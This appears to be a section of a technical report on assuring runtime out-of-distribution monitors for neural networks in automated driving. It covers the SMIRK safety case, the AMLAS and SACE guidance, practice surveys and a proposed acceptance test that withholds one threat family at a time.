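Companies can count such events themselves. Waymo's field monitoring found a car passing a school bus on 22 September 2025, although the police had issued no citation. In October, its engineers identified the cause while analysing a rise in the rate of such passes. The safety performance indicators in UL 4600 are meant to work this way, but a company can track rates only for the types of event it has thought to count.

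Requests to remote staff are another source, because each one records a situation where the software needed help. In Austin, the bus's cameras showed that the remote worker's answer was wrong. A company could estimate how often remote staff answer incorrectly by having other staff review a random sample of the answers, with more time and more camera views. The sample would not include cases where the software was confidently wrong and sent no request.

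## Safety cases, surveys of practice and proposed acceptance tests

Fleet records only become available after a vehicle is released, so an assessor deciding whether to release it has to judge its monitor from the safety case. Few safety cases for learned components are public. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete one for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that uses an OOD detector to monitor its neural network.

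### The claims for SMIRK

SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its Swedish developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. They limited its ODD to a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, standing or moving upright.

When the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, the network searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, the monitor checks the part of the image around the detection, and a few written rules check for impossible detections, such as a flying pedestrian. The car brakes only if the detection passes these checks. If a check raises an alarm, the driver, who is still driving, has to respond.

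In their hazard analysis, the developers identified two hazards. The car might fail to brake for a pedestrian, or it might brake hard for something else, which they call ghost braking. They considered ghost braking much harder to control, because a driver can brake for a pedestrian but cannot counteract an emergency stop. In the safety case, they therefore claim that the learned component finds pedestrians in all valid scenarios and rejects false detections that do not resemble the training data.

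The monitor supports only the claim about false detections. It runs after the network has detected a pedestrian, so it can cancel braking but never start it. If the network misses a pedestrian, the monitor has nothing to check. The same limitation applies to the object detectors that Montoya and colleagues tested.

The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into far fewer numbers and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so its score is the mean squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image. The development data included three of the simulator's eight human figures and only one type of threat, a cylinder. Borg and colleagues set the threshold at 0.004, where the number of validation images the monitor rejected was about the same as the number showing cylinders. That number was only about 60 if the cylinders were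 spread evenly through the data.

SMIRK does not use the monitor for objects closer than 10 metres, where the monitor could not reliably distinguish a cylinder from a person. Once the monitor rejects an object, SMIRK treats it as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter.

### Four shapes and a construction worker

The developers kept four other shapes out of the development data. They used spheres and cones in their own tests, and engineers who had not worked on the network used cubes and pyramids in the final verification. These are the main results of that verification:

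| Measure | Network alone | With monitor | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% | 0.1% |
| Images with a missed pedestrian, within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% | 7% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% | 1% as written, 3% as tested |

Without the monitor, the network exceeded the limit on false detections, partly because it mistook pyramids for people. The monitor rejected every shape and brought false detections well below the limit.

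The last row shows a discrepancy in the safety case. The written requirement is that at most 1% of five-image sequences have more than one image in which the component misses a pedestrian. The test results record a pass, but with a limit of 3%. Under the 1% limit, the network passes alone but fails with its monitor.

Rejecting all four withheld shapes is a good result, but four is a small sample. If each kind of object counts as one trial, the result is compatible with a monitor that misses up to 53% of new kinds (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The thousands of images do not narrow this range, because they show the same few shapes from different distances.

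The verification data also contained new people. Across all distances, the monitor rejected 2,762 correct pedestrian detections, 2,546 (92%) of which were of a construction worker. It rejected 3.8% of correct detections of the worker but only 0.02% of those of a woman in business clothes. In tests of the whole system, SMIRK still braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, including four with the construction worker.

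This system's monitor can therefore make a collision with an unfamiliar-looking pedestrian more likely. A person pushing a bicycle, as in the Tempe crash, might look unlike anyone in the training data, and an alarm would then cancel the braking. Cancelling the braking is a defensible fallback when a driver is in control, but a driverless car could not use it.

The safety argument depends on the assumption that the shapes in the simulator's catalogue adequately represent the objects SMIRK will meet. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios contain only what they script, and that this limits the value of their non-pedestrian examples. The assumption is reasonable in the simulator, where the developers control every object. On a real road it would need supporting evidence, which the safety case does not provide. The safety case also excludes deliberate attacks, which are outside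 the scope of ISO 21448.

### AMLAS and the log of expected errors

SMIRK's safety case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. Developers define what the learned component must do to keep the whole system safe, turn this into measurable requirements, assemble the data, train the model, verify it on data not used in training, and put it into the system. Each stage ends with a template for one part of the safety argument, which the developers fill in with their claims and evidence. The stop-sign example for PAS 8800 follows a similar path.

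Runtime monitoring is part of the last stage. Developers must monitor the model's outputs and internal states and check that the assumptions behind its design still hold. If they assumed daylight, for instance, a car can measure the light level and hand control to the driver when it gets too dark.

Developers must also predict the model's errors from test results and record them in a log. SMIRK's log lists partly hidden pedestrians, distant children and the monitor's poor performance at close range. They must then argue that the system includes "sufficient monitoring of the identified erroneous behaviour". An error caused by an unforeseen threat is not in the log, so this part of the argument can be complete without covering it.

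AMLAS requires developers to justify that they have identified enough of the possible errors. An assessor could use this requirement to ask for tests on withheld threats, although Hawkins and colleagues do not prescribe such tests.

### What SACE adds outside the specified domain

AMLAS covers one learned component, and its companion, SACE, covers the whole autonomous system. The current version of SACE is *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, July 2026). Osborne and Hawkins explain in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* that autonomous systems need more preparation than conventional ones because engineers cannot necessarily rely on a human operator to react safely to unexpected events.

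One of SACE's eight stages deals with operation outside the specified domain. Developers must show that the system recognises when it is leaving the domain, crosses the boundary safely and remains safe enough outside.

Often the system cannot measure the boundary directly. In one of SACE's examples, a car may drive itself only up to a certain intensity of rain, which it cannot measure. Its wipers switch to their fast setting at a lower intensity, so the car stops driving itself when they do. In another example, a drone may fly in steady winds of up to 15 km/h and gusts of up to 20 km/h, but its software applies a single, stricter limit of 12 km/h.

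Developers examine what happens as the system approaches and crosses the boundary of its operating domain in either direction. For each case, they ask whether the system could recognise the boundary too early or too late, miss it, report one that is not there, or keep using an outdated result. For example, if snow showers come and go, a car might switch rapidly between driving itself and handing over control. SACE suggests treating such a car as outside its domain for a minimum period.

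Developers must also define a strategy that keeps the risk as low as possible when the system is outside its operating domain. An underwater vehicle that has sunk too deep can rise back into its domain, but a car that meets unsuitable weather cannot change it. Handing control to a human takes time. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers needed around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over, during which a car at 100 km/h travels almost a kilometre.

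SACE gives much more detail on the fallback than AMLAS does, but it still depends on developers' foresight. Developers start by describing the conditions outside the domain, and the guidance acknowledges that they can analyse only what they can imagine. *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds that a system may be unable to detect that it has left its ODD. It also finds that existing methods for self-adaptive systems detect deviations well but lack a framework for handling them safely.

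### Surveys and interviews

Hodge, Paterson and Habli reviewed the literature on OOD detection from the viewpoint of safety engineers. They found that earlier reviews had not considered how engineers plan, develop and apply these detectors as part of a safety case. Hodge and colleagues (2025) want developers to specify in advance what immediate action follows an alarm, how engineers assess its impact and how they correct the cause. This would make the response to an alarm part of the safety evidence, alongside the detector's accuracy.

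*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) is a broader review, covering machine learning in all kinds of products, most of them not safety-critical. It draws on 136 publications, 100 academic and 36 from "grey" literature such as company blogs and white papers. Methods for monitoring drift and model performance were more mature than those for fairness and similar concerns. Publications often left out the difficulties practitioners face, and few monitoring tools were both automated and easy to adapt.

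Naveed and colleagues also note that correct answers are often unavailable while a system is running, so engineers track changes in inputs and predictions instead. As with drift monitoring of medical devices, a company's experience with tracking these changes is not evidence that its runtime monitor catches dangerous errors.

For *An Investigation of Challenges Encountered When Specifying Training Data and Runtime Monitors for Safety Critical ML Applications*, Heyn and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten practitioners in the car and telecommunications industries. They identified 17 challenges that make training data and runtime monitors hard to specify. Ten interviews are too few to show how common each challenge is, but SMIRK illustrates the problem. Its written requirement for the monitor gives no miss rate, and its threshold depends on how many cylinders happened to be in the data.

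### A test that withholds one threat family at a time

In *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, Chih-Hong Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue that good scores on the usual performance metrics are not enough to support a safety claim. They call for a design process that ties the development, verification and validation of a detector to the system's function and operational domain. For unforeseen threats, such a process needs a test that designers cannot pass by tuning the detector, and the withheld-threat experiment by Dang and colleagues can be adapted for this purpose.

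The team sorts its known threats into families. It removes one family from all the data used to design the monitor and set its threshold, then measures the miss rate, which is the fraction of the network's errors on that family that the monitor accepts. It repeats this for every family and reports the worst miss rate.

Withholding a single threat from tuning is not enough if similar ones remain. SMIRK's developers withheld four shapes but tuned on a fifth, so they tested the monitor on new members of a known family. An early version of the monitor checked the whole image and showed promise at detecting nightfall and heavy fog, but it could not pick out the shapes. The developers then limited it to the area around the detected object, which helped with the shapes. This may have made the monitor less sensitive to changes in the whole scene, and a test with shapes alone would not reveal such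 a loss.

The team must set the false alarm limit before the test, because a monitor that rejects everything has a miss rate of zero. In an example with invented figures, a car's monitor may raise at most one false alarm per hour of ordinary driving. The team collects 200 independent network errors for each of five families, counting each encounter once, however many images it produces.

| Family | Miss rate, family used in tuning | Miss rate, family withheld | 95% confidence interval, withheld |
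|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and fog | 4% | 5% | 2.7% to 9.0% |
| Camera faults | 2% | 3% | 1.4% to 6.4% |
| Glare | 5% | 8% | 5.0% to 12.6% |
| Known objects in unusual positions | 15% | 25% | 19.5% to 31.4% |
| New kinds of object | 12% | 35% | 28.7% to 41.8% |

A conventional report would average the first column of results and give a miss rate of 7.6%, which suggests a 13-fold risk reduction. The withheld-family report gives a miss rate of 35%, with an upper limit of 41.8%. An assessor who uses that limit would accept only about a 2.4-fold reduction.

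Choosing the worst of five results does not make this upper limit too optimistic. The upper limit for the family that is truly the worst is at or above that family's true value in about 97.5% of repeated tests, and the highest limit in the table is at least as high.

If the safety case requires a miss rate of at most 10%, this monitor fails. The engineers could add a second sensor, restrict the operational design domain or redesign the monitor. But if they tune the monitor on the failures they found, they need new objects for the repeat test, so each round of tuning uses up test objects.

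A team that sets its threshold on normal images alone, as Dang and colleagues advise, can withhold all the threat families together and run the test once. But what designers know about threats can also influence their choice of score, as in the drone trial by Torens and colleagues. The file should therefore record which threats they knew about when they chose it.

The team also has to decide whether to remove the family from the network's training data. Removing it from both the network's data and the monitor's is more realistic, because an unforeseen threat would be absent from both. But the team must then train a different network for every family, and Terrosi and colleagues found that a monitor's miss rate can change with the network. Testing the network that will go into the car avoids this problem, but that network may already have learned to handle the threat. If the team can run both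 versions of the test, it should report the higher miss rate.

### Withheld threats are still threats somebody thought of

The most serious objection is that the test can only withhold families of errors that someone has already listed. The confidence interval describes how much the miss rate might change with another 200 errors from the same family, so it gives no information about a sixth family.

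Tests on five families are weak evidence of how the monitor will perform on a new one. If the new family came from the same pool as the five, with no systematic difference, each of the six would be equally likely to be the hardest for the monitor. There would then be a one-in-six chance (17%) that the new family has a higher miss rate than any already tested. Reducing that chance to 5% would require testing 19 families, by the same reasoning that gives conformal calibration its false alarm guarantee. This calculation ignores measurement error within each family.

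The real chance is probably higher, because the five families are not a random sample of what can happen on a road. People tend to list threats that are familiar or easy to simulate.

One reply is to have an independent team choose the threats and keep them secret until the test. The designers then cannot tune the monitor to those threats, and people from another company or country may think of different ones. SMIRK's verification was partly independent, since separate engineers ran it, but the project's data specification listed all five shapes. The street-scene trial by Henriksson and colleagues came closer to such a test because it used other teams' images.

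The independent team can also use software to widen its search. Hodge and colleagues (2026) use one language model to propose scenarios for an autonomous robot and a second to criticise them. The system runs the revised scenarios in simulation, then generates variations of those that expose weaknesses, along with new ones. Hodge and colleagues report that it found more edge cases and hazards than the baseline methods they tested.

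Such a system may propose combinations that no engineer would have written down. But its prompts contain the developers' requirements and descriptions, and it has the same limits as its simulator. Secret threats and generated scenarios make the sample of families broader and harder for the designers to predict, but not random.

The other reply is to limit the claim to the five named families of threats. The safety case would state that the monitor misses no more than about 42% of the network's errors from these families, and it would make no claim about other threats. The assessor can then count every error from an unlisted threat as a miss, which is the cautious position in the dispute over safety credit. This claim is honest and testable, but it gives the manufacturer no credit for detecting unanticipated hazards, which is the monitor's main purpose.

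The two replies work best together. The limited claim determines how much credit the monitor should get, and the secret threats test whether its performance carries over to threats its designers did not prepare for. Failure on a secret threat is strong evidence that performance does not carry over reliably, while success is weaker evidence that it does, though more persuasive when the test includes more threat families of more varied kinds.

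### The rest of the evidence file

Besides a good result on withheld families, the file would need evidence on four other matters to justify accepting a monitor.

**Independence from the network.** The file should list everything the monitor shares with the network, including sensors, training images and internal values. SMIRK's monitor uses the same camera as its network and was trained on the same development data. The team should also test the monitor and network together, because how often both fail at once can't be determined from the list.

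The file should give the false alarm rate per hour of normal operation and the consequence of each alarm. It should also break the rate down by the people and conditions involved. SMIRK's overall rate of missed pedestrians stayed within its limit, but nearly all the needless rejections affected construction workers. An average would hide this if they were rare in the test data.

The file should show that the fallback can bring the system to a safe state before the hazard causes harm. Suppose a car travels at 100 km/h and its monitor waits for three suspicious images in a row, at 10 images a second. The car covers about 8 metres while the monitor decides and another 55 metres while braking at 7 metres per second squared, so the first suspicious image must come when the threat is at least 63 metres away. If the fallback is a 35-second handover, no camera sees far enough ahead. The team should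 measure these times with the real fallback, under the same conditions that triggered the alarm.

In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues require developers to repeat the deployment stage whenever they update the component. For a monitor, this should include a new withheld-family test, even if only the network has changed. The file should identify the versions of the network, monitor and threshold used for each result. It should also record which secret threats the designers have since seen, so that nobody counts those as withheld in the next test.
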